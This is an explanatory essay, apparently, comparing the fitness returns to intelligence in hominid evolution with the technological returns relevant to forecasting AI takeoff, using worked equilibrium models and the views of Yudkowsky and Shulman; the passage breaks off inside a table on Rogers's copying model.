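# Returns to Intelligence in Ancestral and Technological Settings

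## The two payoffs of intelligence

Human intelligence is a product of natural selection, the process by which inherited traits spread when their bearers leave more descendants. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) reports that brain size tripled between the australopiths, upright ancestors of humans with brains slightly larger than a chimpanzee's, and modern people. For nearly all of the four million years this took, a gain in intelligence mattered only to the extent that it helped someone survive and raise children. In recent centuries, intelligence has also produced scientific discoveries, machines, and influence over large societies.

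People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) care about the newer payoff, because they want to know how much an AI system would gain by becoming more intelligent than any human. For a long time no machine came close to humans in general ability, so many forecasters relied on human evolution, the one case of growing intelligence that had left a record. They had to use evidence about how intelligence helped our ancestors have children to infer how it would help an AI system make discoveries. How reliable that inference is depends on how the two payoffs are related.

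### Intelligence, fitness and returns

Intelligence here means ability across many cognitive tasks, such as remembering, planning, learning a language, reasoning about quantities and guessing what others intend. It makes sense to use one word for all of these because people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and Geary (2020), in *Mitochondrial Functions, Cognition, and the Evolution of Intelligence*, counts it among the most replicated findings in the behavioural sciences. Breadth of ability also sets humans apart from other primates. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists arithmetic, spatial, economic and political problems among those that humans solve far better.

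The positive manifold describes human abilities, though, and a machine's abilities need not correlate in the same way. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of chess programs in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). These programs surpassed human players by methods that did not carry over to other human abilities.

Fitness is an organism's expected contribution of descendants to later generations, relative to others in its population. Because fitness is an expected value, a healthy girl's chance death by lightning at fifteen does not mean her fitness was low. Fitness is also relative, so a run of wet years that gives every family one more surviving child raises nobody's fitness.

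A marginal return is the extra payoff from one more unit of something, starting from the present level, and it can be very different from the payoff of the whole. A forager can't survive without a brain, yet slightly more brain might add almost nothing. Returns diminish when each further unit adds less than the one before. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles include diminishing returns in a mathematical model in which skill helps an individual extract energy from her surroundings. If returns diminish strongly, her efficiency soon levels off, however much more she learns. Further learning keeps increasing her efficiency if returns diminish weakly, as they might where a group has a large stock of accumulated knowledge.

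Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People disagree about how fast and how abrupt it is, and they measure it differently. A report on takeoff speeds from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, measures from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. Under another common definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually and takeoff still not count as slow under this definition, if AI had little effect on the economy until it was close to transforming it.

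### Two chains of cause

Intelligence stands in the middle of a chain. Something produces it, and it produces something else. In the setting where humans evolved, the chain ran like this:

- brain tissue and learning time → cognitive ability → food and allies → surviving children

For an AI system it runs like this:

- computing power and training → cognitive ability → proofs and designs → discoveries, machines and influence

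Carl Shulman, who has long studied AI forecasting, compares human brains and childhoods to AI models and training in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. A human has a brain about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and a longer childhood in which to learn, much as an AI developer might build a bigger model and train it for longer. But a long childhood increases the risk that a predator or disease kills an animal before it can use what it has learned, while a long training run mostly costs the developer money. Shulman describes the cost of adding processors as close to linear.

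Intelligence benefited ancestral humans in ways that have almost no parallel in AI systems. *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* argues that the enlarged human brain increased survival and reproductive success by enabling complex social strategies, better ways of getting food and innovative problem solving. An AI system has no offspring, and its developers and users judge it by what it produces for them.

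Each arrow has its own rate of exchange, so each needs its own name. The cognitive return is the gain in cognitive ability from more of an input, whether that is brain tissue, learning time or computing power. The fitness return to intelligence is the extra reproductive success that a small gain in cognitive ability brings in a given environment. The technological return to intelligence is the extra scientific, engineering or strategic output that a gain in ability brings. For small changes the rates multiply along a chain:

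- fitness gained per unit of brain tissue = cognitive return on brain tissue × fitness return to intelligence
- output gained per unit of computing power = cognitive return on computing power × technological return to intelligence

The upper and lower lines share no factors on their right-hand sides. They have only cognitive ability in common, which is the gain in each line's first factor and the input in its second. Yudkowsky separates the two biological factors in the same way, and notes that John von Neumann, reputedly one of the cleverest people who ever lived, had one child.

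Biologists also can't assume that the last links of the ancestral chain hold just because they sound sensible. In *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?*, Madden, Ellis and colleagues (2025) collected 45 studies that had tested the cognition of individual animals and then tracked how they fared. Nobody can count an animal's descendants for all later generations, so the studies used stand-ins for fitness, such as survival to the next year or the number of fledglings. Of 211 relationships between cognition and fitness, across 26 species, more than 70% were statistically non-significant. Most of the significant ones were positive. Researchers therefore can't infer that an animal is fitter because it is smarter, and have to measure the two separately. The result doesn't show that cognition is useless to animals, since a trait so useful that every member of a species now has it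 leaves no differences to measure.

A hunter who plans well notices that deer come down to the river at dusk, works out which way the wind will blow, and posts two companions where the deer are likely to bolt. Her camp eats better as a result. But once she can reliably outwit a deer, outwitting it by a wider margin brings in no more meat, which is Yudkowsky's illustration of diminishing fitness returns. Shulman also told Patel that even for a hunter who is very good at planning, throwing the spear harder can make a big difference, and the muscle for it takes energy that a brain could have used. Even with enough meat, her children may die of an infection before they grow up.

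The same woman could instead work in a drawing office, designing a pump. She foresees that a valve will jam when silt gets in, moves it to where a fitter can reach it, and leaves out a part that she can see will never do anything. A factory can build ten thousand pumps from her drawing, each better for her foresight, and the next designer can start from her pump. This payoff doesn't depend on how many children she has. But her foresight may also achieve nothing, because no foundry can cast the housing or because the only way to learn whether a seal lasts five years is to wait five years. Any input other than intelligence that limits output when intelligence is plentiful is a bottleneck, and the pump's bottlenecks differ from those of the hunt.

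The ways intelligence benefits a hunter and a designer have at most planning in common, and even the planning partly differs. A hunter plans with tracks, weather and the tempers of her companions, while a designer uses numbers and drawings. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) argues that abstract reasoning is rewarded more in contemporary society than it was in the environment where humans evolved, and that demand has changed most for particular abilities such as numeracy and literacy, for which there has been little specific selection.

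The processes that improve ability also differ. Natural selection keeps whatever produces more descendants in the next few generations, while people who build AI will keep whatever makes it more useful. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has stressed this contrast, and *Continuing the takeoffs debate* examines it.

### Why human intelligence stopped where it did

Average brain volume in the genus *Homo* rose from about 600 cubic centimetres in *Homo habilis* to about 1,350 in people today, according to *From fossils to mind*, but González-Forero and Gómez-Robles note a modest decrease within roughly the last ten thousand years. Brain volume is only a rough guide to intelligence, but the end of this growth raises a question that Bostrom and colleagues put to anyone who proposes to improve on the human body: "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" There are two usual answers for intelligence.

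One explanation is that the brain's energy needs and the difficulty of childbirth limited intelligence. An adult brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy. In children, at the age when connections between neurons form fastest, the brain's share exceeds 60% of resting metabolism. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* explains that animals cannot reduce the brain's energy supply during starvation, and that an interruption tends to do lasting damage. Walking upright also limits the width of the birth canal, which limited the size of a newborn's head. On this account, a more intelligent forager might have gained a good deal, but the larger brain required would have led to too many deaths from starvation or too many mothers dying in childbirth.

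The other answer is that extra intelligence no longer brought much benefit. Foragers could already outwit deer, find tubers and keep track of who owed whom a favour, and a slightly better mind would have done these things about equally well. Greater intelligence also had drawbacks, but even modest ones would have been enough to stop its growth because the benefit was so small.

Invented numbers can show how the two accounts differ. Suppose a small increase in intelligence would have given a forager 0.3 more surviving children through better food and alliances, but the larger brain would have meant 0.3 fewer through hunger and obstructed births. Now suppose both effects were 0.01 instead. Selection for intelligence stops in either case because the population has reached a selection equilibrium, the level of a trait at which its marginal fitness benefit equals its marginal fitness cost. A fossil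 skull can show roughly where that equilibrium was, but not how large the benefit and cost were.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that plentiful food and caesarean sections have relaxed the old limits on brain growth. If those limits kept a large benefit of greater intelligence out of reach, relaxing them makes that benefit available. If greater intelligence instead brought diminishing returns, relaxing them adds very little, unless the new circumstances also create new uses for intelligence.

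Writers on brain evolution do not always distinguish constraints on brain size from the benefits of a large brain. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, argue that several factors often given as explanations for large brains are really constraints on their size. These factors help explain how large a brain an animal could support, but not how a larger brain benefited it.

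Adding brain tissue could also bring diminishing cognitive returns, regardless of its effect on fitness. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, calculates that as a primate brain grows, the wiring between its regions takes up a growing share of its volume, from about 35% in humans to about half in a hypothetical primate with a brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres. He estimates that processing capacity peaks near 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the present human size. If he is right, human brains stopped growing well short of that limit.

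Selection may not have acted directly on brains for what they did for their owners, although both of the usual answers also assume it did. In the model of González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, brain size evolves to human proportions as a by-product of selection for fertility, because the conditions in which the simulated individuals grow up genetically link the two traits. They call this answer relatively uncertain because it comes from a single model, though that model reproduces much of the fossil record.

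Both accounts are about fitness, and the 0.3 and 0.01 above are numbers of children. In the first, the drawbacks of a bigger brain would have reduced the number of descendants by more than the extra intelligence increased it, and in the second, extra intelligence no longer increased that number. Neither account covers how much intelligence helps people prove theorems or design pumps. People whose ancestors never wrote down a number can learn calculus, and such unused abilities puzzled Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin.

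### Three inferences about AI

Three arguments lead from this history to a forecast about AI, and they do not all point the same way.

According to the argument from stopping, selection stopped raising human intelligence because more of it was no longer worth having, so an AI system would gain little by going far beyond the human level.

Hominid brains kept getting larger for millions of years, even though larger brains use more energy. Yudkowsky infers from this growth that the returns to greater intelligence were large throughout that period, and he expects them to be large for an AI that improves itself.

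The argument from chimpanzees is that a small biological change had an enormous result. Ancestors no more capable than chimpanzees gave rise, in a short time by geological standards, to a species with language and science that dominates the world. AI may make a similar leap, and *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes this comparison as the usual evidence for expecting that leap to be discontinuous.

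## What natural selection weighs when brains grow

The argument from stopping and Yudkowsky's argument from growth use the same skull evidence but reach opposite conclusions about AI. Simple algebra shows how strong a conclusion each argument can support.

### The equilibrium condition

Let b stand for everything an animal invests in its brain, including tissue, energy and years of growth, in a single unit. The investment produces cognitive ability, C(b). Ability brings a fitness benefit, F(C), in food, allies and escapes from predators. The brain also has a fitness cost, K(b), in hunger, difficult births and late breeding. Net fitness is then:

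- W(b) = F(C(b)) − K(b)

A mutation for a slightly larger brain tends to spread if it increases W and to die out if it decreases W. Brain size therefore settles where a small change in b makes no difference to W, and the chain rule of calculus gives the condition for that:

- F′(C) × C′(b) = K′(b)

Here F′(C) is the fitness return to intelligence, C′(b) is the cognitive return on the brain, and K′(b) is the marginal loss of fitness from a larger brain. (W must also curve downward at that point, or selection would push brain size away from it.) The left side is a product because a larger brain increases fitness only through the ability it produces. More elaborate models include the same links. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, for example, a larger brain directly lowers fitness and can offset this only by holding more knowledge about such things as food, predators and tools.

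Much of the disadvantage of a larger brain is that it uses energy the rest of the body could have used. Cells carry energy in a molecule called ATP, which any organ can use. Yudkowsky reasons that if one more unit of ATP added more to fitness in the immune system than in the brain, mutants that moved energy to the immune system would leave more descendants. This shift would continue until one more unit added about the same fitness in both.

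That is a reasonable idealisation, but biologists have had trouble identifying which organ is reduced to compensate for a larger brain. Heldstab, Isler and colleagues (2022), in *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates*, report that larger brains are associated with weaker immune responses in guppies and bats but not in birds or rodents. They also find little evidence that larger-brained birds or mammals have smaller guts. The pattern is clearer for reproduction. Larger-brained mammals, birds, amphibians and fish breed later and less often than smaller-brained relatives, so a good part of K(b) may come from having offspring later and having fewer of them.

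### Why brain size cannot separate the two returns

Take a forager whose ability simply equals her investment, so that C = b, and whose benefit from ability levels off at a ceiling of 10:

- F = 10(1 − e^−C)

The number e is about 2.718, so e^−C is 1 when C is zero and shrinks towards zero as C grows. Her net fitness is 10(1 − e^−b) − b, where b is the cost. As b grows, net fitness changes at the rate 10e^−b − 1, which is zero when e^−b is one tenth. The optimum is therefore b = ln 10, the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3.

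Now suppose that in another species ability levels off as the brain grows, C = 1 − e^−b, and each unit of ability adds the same amount to fitness, F = 10C. Substituting the first formula into the second gives the same net fitness as before, so the optimal brain size is again 2.3.

| At the optimum, b = 2.3 | Benefit of ability levels off | Ability itself levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive return, C′(b) | 1 | 0.1 |
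| Fitness return, F′(C) | 1 | 10 |
| Product | 1 | 1 |
| Ability after doubling the brain | Twice as high | 10% higher |

Even perfect skull measurements could not distinguish a case where the benefit of greater ability levels off from one where ability itself levels off as brains grow. In the first case, a larger brain would add a great deal of ability that a forager has no use for. In the second, it would add hardly any ability, but a forager who became smarter in some other way would gain enormously. Yudkowsky accepts this limit on the evidence. He thinks the modest size of human heads caps the combined return but does not show how much of that cap comes from each factor.

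His own illustration of falling cognitive returns uses hot dogs. Each bun takes one unit of work to make. The first hot dog also takes one unit, but the second takes two, the third takes three, and so on. Nine meals therefore take 54 units, 9 for the buns and 45 for the hot dogs. Even if a machine made the buns without using any of this work, 54 units wouldn't be enough for a tenth meal, because ten hot dogs take 55. A brain could have the same problem if one region scaled badly and all the others depended on it.

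Experimenters can separate the cognitive return on a larger brain from the fitness return by changing brain size and measuring ability and fitness independently. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, defend an experiment in which they bred guppies for larger or smaller brains. The large-brained females did better in a learning task, which suggests a positive cognitive return, although Healy and Rowe disputed that interpretation. But large-brained females also grew more slowly in their first ten weeks, according to *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*. The fitness return differed by sex. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* found that brain size affected the survival of females but not of males when predators were a threat. Nobody can run such an experiment on hominids,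 and their skulls show only the combined result.

### The same optimum with different outputs

If the forager whose benefit levels off doubles her ability from 2.3 to 4.6, her benefit increases from 9.0 to 9.9. Her cost increases by 2.3, so her net fitness falls from 6.7 to 5.3 and selection removes the change.

Suppose the same ability also produces something that has no effect on her children, such as proofs, and that this output grows as C squared. Doubling her ability then quadruples the output. Selection would still remove the change, because proofs do not appear in W. The argument from stopping therefore doesn't work as a deduction, since a population can be at exactly the point where more intelligence would lower fitness but multiply some other output.

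The square is an arbitrary choice that makes the other output look good. Suppose instead that output is 10(1 − e^−3C), an equally arbitrary choice, which levels off three times as fast as the forager's benefit. At her optimum the output is 9.99 out of a possible 10, and doubling her ability adds less than 0.01. Technology could behave like this wherever a bottleneck sets a ceiling that people have almost reached. The forager's optimum is the same in both versions, so it is not evidence for either.

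Someone could still defend the argument from stopping as a rough induction: if more intelligence stopped helping with hunting and gathering, it will probably stop helping with engineering at about the same level. This requires two further premises. The first is that brains stopped growing because the fitness return flattened, rather than because births became too dangerous or neurons stopped adding ability. The second is that hunting and gathering are similar to engineering in how much intelligence is useful. The equilibrium condition supports neither premise, and only evidence about engineering can support the second.

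### Better algorithms and bigger brains

We may learn more from how brains grew over time than from their size at one moment. Yudkowsky imagines a mutation that provides a better neural algorithm, so that the same thinking takes 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra ability were worth little, or extra neurons added little ability, the brain would shrink and the body would use the saved energy elsewhere. Similarly, people whose rooms are already bright enough spend less on lighting when bulbs become more efficient. But people in dim rooms may buy so much more light that they spend more in total, which economists call the Jevons paradox.

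Yudkowsky concludes from the growth of hominid brains that better algorithms had made a larger brain more worthwhile, and that the cognitive and fitness returns both stayed substantial throughout that growth.

The worked example reproduces this reasoning and extends it. If C = ab, where a is how much ability each unit of brain produces, the optimum becomes b = ln(10a)/a.

| Ability per unit of brain, a | Optimal brain, b | Resulting ability, C |
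|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.27 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

As algorithms improve, ability rises throughout the table, but the brain grows only until a reaches about 0.27 and then shrinks. A species whose brain is growing because its algorithms are improving is still in the upper part of the table, where the benefit of ability is some way from leveling off.

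Marginal benefit equals marginal cost at any equilibrium, both before and after the brain grows. The claim that marginal returns rose must therefore mean that the return at a given brain size rose, so that a brain that used to be large enough was now too small.

The argument also assumes that hominids got more ability from each unit of brain. Yudkowsky thinks that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is algorithmic, because organs can change size quickly under strong selection, and enlarging an australopith's brain alone would not have taken so long. Shulman attributes more of the difference to size. He told Patel that the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's counts of neurons suggest that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. But he also thinks language and technology made a large brain more valuable, since a child among knowledgeable people learns more useful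 skills per year. This would also increase *a* in the formula, so the Jevons argument can work without better algorithms if children learn more from the people around them.

A more serious difficulty is that brains can also grow because each unit of brain reduces fitness by less than before. If a brain of size b reduces fitness by kb in the original example, the optimum is ln(10/k), and halving k from 1 increases it from 2.3 to 3.0 without any change in algorithms or the uses of ability. The marginal return at the new optimum is half what it was, because the last unit of brain has to add only half as much benefit to be worth having. Heldstab and colleagues give reasons to think that something like this happened. Humans use up to 800 kilocalories a day more than other great apes do, they obtain unusually large amounts of energy through hunting and gathering, and help from fathers and other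 relatives lets mothers raise large-brained children without breeding very slowly.

So the growth of hominid brains shows less than Yudkowsky's wording suggests, but it does show that, if selection drove the growth, the marginal return on a larger brain was above zero at each size along the way. More easily obtained energy would not have led to larger brains if the additional brain tissue had brought no benefit.

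A small advantage could have sustained four million years of brain growth. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, calculate that a mutation which increases fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. Seventeen such mutations could follow one another in four million years, and many more could spread at the same time. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate of only 0.0004 per generation for the selection differential on human brain weight during the Pleistocene. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, obtains human-sized brains in a model with no direct selection on brain size or skill.

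Yudkowsky says we can learn very little about quantities from the record. He also thinks that returns may have levelled off lately. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people today, and many people with larger heads than average were born without killing their mothers, so he doubts that head size was tightly constrained. He infers that selection for larger brains has not been strong in very recent evolutionary history. Brains may even have shrunk as they became more efficient, which need not mean that people became less intelligent. In the last two rows of the table, the brain shrinks by a third while ability rises by 30%.

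### Shulman's near balance

In 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked Shulman why, if intelligence is so powerful, all humans aren't as smart as the smartest ones. Shulman answered that the drawbacks and benefits of more cognitive ability have been close to balance, even in recent history. He said people have been "dying left and right" for most of history, and intelligence would seldom have saved them.

Infectious disease killed a very large proportion of people, and energy used by the immune system directly reduced that risk. Famine made disease deadlier, and a body that needed less food was more likely to last until the next harvest. Slightly better planning was a modest benefit by comparison.

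Shulman also points to mutational load, the slightly harmful mutations that a population carries. Every generation adds new ones, some of which damage brain function and some of which damage resistance to malaria. Selection removes mutations faster the more they reduce fitness. If malaria kills many more people than slightly poor planning does, the mutations that weaken resistance disappear first and those that impair the brain persist. Rapid adaptation to new conditions can make this worse. When people took up farming, gene variants that helped them digest starch or milk spread quickly, and could carry along harmful variants nearby on the same chromosome.

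Mutational load complicates the equilibrium condition, which treats intelligence as something a population gains by using more energy. It would keep average ability below the best level that a given brain could reach, without saving any energy. The effect would be largest where the fitness return to intelligence is small, because weak selection removes mutations slowly. Some of the variation in ability among living people may therefore come from harmful mutations that selection has not removed, and correcting them would raise ability without requiring a larger brain.

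In Shulman's account, a longer childhood lets an animal learn more but makes it less likely to reach adulthood. If a small mammal has a 50% chance of dying every three months, its chance of living for thirty months is 1 in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024. Shulman says that extending childhood from three months to thirty therefore reduces the benefit of learning by a factor of 1,024. The exact factor is 512, since half the animals would have died in the first three months anyway. Either way, the chance of surviving childhood falls exponentially with its length, so natural selection works against long childhoods in mice.

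A rule for when to stop learning follows from this. Let V(T) be the value of what an animal knows after learning for a time T, and let m be its death rate, so that a fraction e^−mT survives to use the knowledge. The product V(T)e^−mT is greatest where:

- V′(T)/V(T) = m

Another month of learning is worthwhile if it increases the value of an animal's knowledge by a larger percentage than the percentage of animals that die that month. For the small mammal, m is about 0.23, so another month of learning must make it about 23% more capable. If only 1% of a species' young died each year, another year of childhood would have to make them about 1% more capable.

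This helps explain how humans could evolve such long childhoods. Their large bodies, group living and language all either reduce m or increase the value of a year of learning. Learning may also have lengthened childhood by making life safer. *Foraging and the importance of knowledge in Pemba, Tanzania* attributes to Kaplan and colleagues the theory that children spend many years learning to get rich but difficult foods, and as adults use those skills to reduce their own risk of death and feed larger families. Shulman describes humans as having entered a self-reinforcing niche of this kind. The return to intelligence could therefore have been high enough to enlarge brains for a long time and still have ended near balance, which makes his account compatible with Yudkowsky's.

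### The arithmetic of a doubled brain

Shulman supports the near balance with a calculation. Human brain size has a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of about 10%, and its correlation with cognitive ability is 0.25 to 0.3. He told Patel that doubling the brain would therefore mean an increase of eight standard deviations in brain size and, at a correlation of 0.25, two in cognitive ability.

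If one standard deviation in brain size is 10% of the average brain, a doubling is ten standard deviations, not eight, which gives a gain of 2.5 standard deviations in ability. If each standard deviation instead makes the brain 10% larger than the last, a doubling takes a little over seven, which gives 1.8. On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, the gain is between 27 and 38 points, so his error makes little difference.

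The correlation between brain size and intelligence matters more. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports a correlation of 0.24 from a meta-analysis of more than 8,000 people, and 0.276 from 18,426 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. In healthy adults who took better intelligence tests, it was 0.39. Earlier UK Biobank estimates were as low as 0.177, but they relied on one short reasoning test, and *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* gives reasons to doubt that this test is a valid measure by itself. For a difference of ten standard deviations in brain size, these correlations imply a difference of 1.8 to 3.9 standard deviations in ability.

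Even a perfectly measured correlation would be a poor guide to the effect of doubling brain size. If brain sizes follow a bell curve, the largest brain among 18,000 people is about four standard deviations above the average, and nobody has ever had a brain ten standard deviations above it. The calculation extends a straight line to more than twice the distance covered by the data. The correlation may also not be causal. Yudkowsky mentions that childhood nutrition and resistance to parasites could affect both brain size and test scores. Men and women differ substantially in brain size but hardly at all in average intelligence, so differences in wiring can offset differences in volume.

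The line could equally be too flat. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's. Counted in the same two ways, the difference is about 7 or 11.5 human standard deviations of brain size, so at a correlation of 0.25 the line predicts a gain of only 25 to 43 IQ points. That seems far too small for the difference between an animal without language and one that builds telescopes. Shulman believes that scale explains much of that difference. His view is consistent with his estimate for a doubled human brain only if returns to brain size are much steeper between species than within one, perhaps because childhood and culture expanded along with the brain.

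In his account, the brain's share of the body's energy rises from 20% to 40%. This would be right if the body's total energy use stayed fixed, but then the other organs together would have a quarter less energy. If the forager ate more instead, she would need 20% more food, and her brain's share would be a third.

Shulman then asks whether two standard deviations of ability would be worth this. He uses modern incomes as a generous test, since modern societies reward ability highly, and says the average return is a "one or two percent proportional increase". He doesn't say whether that is per standard deviation or per IQ point. If it is per standard deviation, the doubled brain brings 2 to 4% more income, and his conclusion that the benefit is modest looks safe. If it is per IQ point, the doubled brain brings 30 to 60% more, and a forager who obtained that much extra food could easily feed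 it. So the calculation doesn't show that the benefits and drawbacks of a larger brain nearly balance. Shulman offers better evidence when he observes that human populations show no sign of the rapid, strong selection for intelligence that a large net benefit would have produced.

### Where selection leaves room for improvement

Even if natural selection exactly balanced the benefits of intelligence against its drawbacks, greater intelligence could still be beneficial in other circumstances. Bostrom and Sandberg propose testing a human enhancement by asking why humans have not already evolved it. If nobody can find a plausible reason, the enhancement probably has a hidden drawback. Bostrom and colleagues mention mice genetically engineered for better memory that also turned out to be more sensitive to pain.

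One acceptable reason is a changed trade-off. The human body suits a forager's life, but people now live differently. Plentiful food, caesarean sections and the greater safety of a slow childhood reduce the burden of additional brain growth. Other changes create new demands. Foragers seem to have needed to count only to five or ten, and a forager absorbed in one task might have missed an approaching predator, whereas an office worker has to ignore her surroundings for hours. In the worked example, reducing the burden alone has a limited effect. The burden per unit of brain would have to fall to a tenth of its original level before the optimal brain size doubled.

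Another reason is what Bostrom and Sandberg call value discordance: people want things that do not increase fitness. Contraception is the clearest example, but their example of mathematical ability is more relevant here. More of it might have reduced a forager's fitness, and might still do so today, yet be worth having for a better job or the pleasure of mathematics. They still require the enhancer to work out how fitness would be reduced, in case the ability brings serious illness and not merely fewer children. The forager whose output grew as C squared is a case of value discordance with a known drawback, since her brain uses 2.3 more and brings in 0.9.

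What is good for society may also differ from what increases an individual's fitness. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that an unusually compassionate forager could have benefited her whole group while leaving fewer descendants herself. An inventor whose neighbours copy her would be in a similar position.

Evolutionary restrictions have also kept evolution from making some changes that would have increased fitness. Cells cannot make high-performance silicon chips, even though a forager might have found one useful. Evolution can also get stuck when every small change reduces fitness. People might do better with no appendix, but a slightly smaller appendix becomes infected more easily, so selection may never eliminate it. Other improvements haven't had time to spread.

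Powell and Buchanan criticised the test for assuming that evolution produces the best possible organism. Bostrom and colleagues reply that it is meant to find where evolution falls short. Anyone who overestimates evolution will reject some good proposals, but can be more confident in those that pass. The test therefore supports only the narrow inference from the human equilibrium that ordinary mutations probably could not easily have made foragers more intelligent without drawbacks. The inference doesn't cover changes that had drawbacks too great for a forager, that brought benefits other than more descendants, or that needed materials no cell can make.

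### Which costs carry over to AI

All three exceptions apply to an AI system. Developers build it from silicon, run it on electricity and want discoveries from it. The human equilibrium therefore sets no upper limit on its intelligence, although this doesn't mean greater intelligence would be cheap or useful.

Many of the drawbacks of larger brains in Shulman's account don't apply to AI. The birth canal limits the size of a baby's head but not the size of a data centre. Starvation does lasting harm to a brain, whereas a power cut need not damage a computer. Building a larger model doesn't take energy away from an immune system. Mutational load has no close equivalent, because engineers can copy a trained model exactly and check the copy for errors. Early death also matters much less, because a developer can save a half-trained model and resume training the next day, whereas a forager's twenty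 years of learning are lost when she dies unless she taught someone else.

In Shulman's view, this makes animals badly undertrained by comparison. He told Patel that the Chinchilla result, a finding by the AI company DeepMind about how much data a model of a given size should learn from, would suggest many millions of years of education for a brain of human size. That figure depends on equating neurons with the adjustable numbers in an AI model and a childhood with a body of text, and nobody has a reliable way to convert either. The contrast in tradeoffs doesn't depend on that conversion.

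For AI, financial costs replace the biological constraints. Developers pay for chips, electricity, cooling and researchers with money they could spend on something else, just as a body could use its brain's energy for muscle. Shulman adds that much of the recent growth in AI came from moving money and scientists over from other fields, which can happen only once. If this shift didn't produce sufficiently capable systems, he expected progress to slow to nearer the pace of general economic growth.

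A linear price for processors also doesn't imply a linear price for ability. Suppose that ability increases by the same amount each time computing power multiplies by ten. Each step then costs ten times as much as the last, so the expense grows exponentially with ability, like the penalty that mortality imposes on a mouse's childhood. As some evidence against the harshest versions of this relationship, Yudkowsky notes that hominids became far more capable over five million years without a hundredfold increase in brain size. But he believes their algorithms also improved, and he says the record contains almost no quantitative information about larger brains with constant algorithms.

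A developer therefore also has an equilibrium, where the value of a little more output equals the price of the computing power needed to produce it. This holds even if output accelerates with ability. Suppose ability is the natural logarithm of computing power, C = ln x, output is worth 100C², and each unit of computing power costs 1. The developer should then buy about 1,460 units, which gives an ability of 7.3. If output becomes ten times as valuable, she should buy nearly fourteen times as much computing power, but ability rises by only about a third, to 9.9. With a better algorithm, she could reach a higher ability on the same budget, as the hominids in the Jevons argument did.

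A developer can also have a reason not to wait, because a trained model loses much of its commercial value when a rival releases a better one. The rule for childhood then applies, with m as the percentage of the model's value lost to competitors each month instead of mortality. Another month of training is worthwhile only if it increases the model's value by a larger percentage than m.

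## Why an invention may pay its inventor little

The forager whose proofs had no effect on her children was an extreme case, since most of what foragers invented was useful to them. But a useful invention did not necessarily increase its inventor's fitness, because fitness is relative and other people could copy the invention.

Suppose each of the 100 women in a group would raise two children. One of them invents a better fish trap, which lets any woman who uses it throughout her adult life raise 0.2 more children on average. The energy and time her cleverness takes reduce her own total by 0.05. Her neighbours copy the trap after a tenth of their adult lives has passed, so each of them gains 0.18. The inventor therefore averages 2.15 children and each neighbour 2.18. Her invention has given the group about 18 more children, but she has fewer than anyone else in it. The genes that made her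 inventive become slightly less common within the group, although they helped it grow.

The private return to an invention is its benefit to the inventor, and the social return is its total benefit to everyone. The inventor of the trap receives about 1% of the social return, before subtracting what she lost by inventing it. Selection within the group depends on even less, because her only advantage over her neighbours is a head start worth 0.02 of a child.

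*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes a similar case in northwest Greenland. The Polar Inuit lost the knowledge of how to make kayaks, fish spears and bows, apparently after an epidemic in the 1820s killed their older members. Inuit from Baffin Island brought the tools back in about 1862. The Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and their shrinking population began to grow. A tool that everyone adopts at once can enlarge a population without giving any family a lasting lead over the others.

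### Rogers's model of copying

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), the anthropologist Alan Rogers worked out what free copying does to a population. He imagined an animal called the snerdwump, which has two possible behaviours and lives in an environment with two possible states. In his numerical example, a snerdwump has a fitness of 2 if its behaviour suits the environment and 0 if it doesn't. A disturbance occurs in 80% of generations, after which the two states are equally likely.

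Some snerdwumps are learners. They investigate the environment for themselves and always find the right behaviour, but the search reduces their fitness by 0.9, to 1.1. The others are copiers. They adopt the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation, and copying itself does not reduce their fitness.

The first copier in a population of learners copies someone who was right a generation ago. The environment has a 20% chance of having stayed undisturbed since then, and after a disturbance she is still right half the time. She is therefore right 60% of the time, which gives her a fitness of 1.2. A learner's fitness is only 1.1, so copiers spread.

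As they spread, they increasingly copy one another. If a share q of the population copies, then a fraction 1 − q of copiers get information that is one generation old, a fraction q(1 − q) get information that is two generations old, and so on. Two-generation-old information has only a 4% chance of having escaped a disturbance. Rogers assumes that habits settle much faster than genes change, which allows him to add up this series for a fixed q:

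- copier's fitness = 1 + 0.2(1 − q)/(1 − 0.2q)

| Share who copy, q | Copier's fitness | Learner's fitness | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 1.16 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
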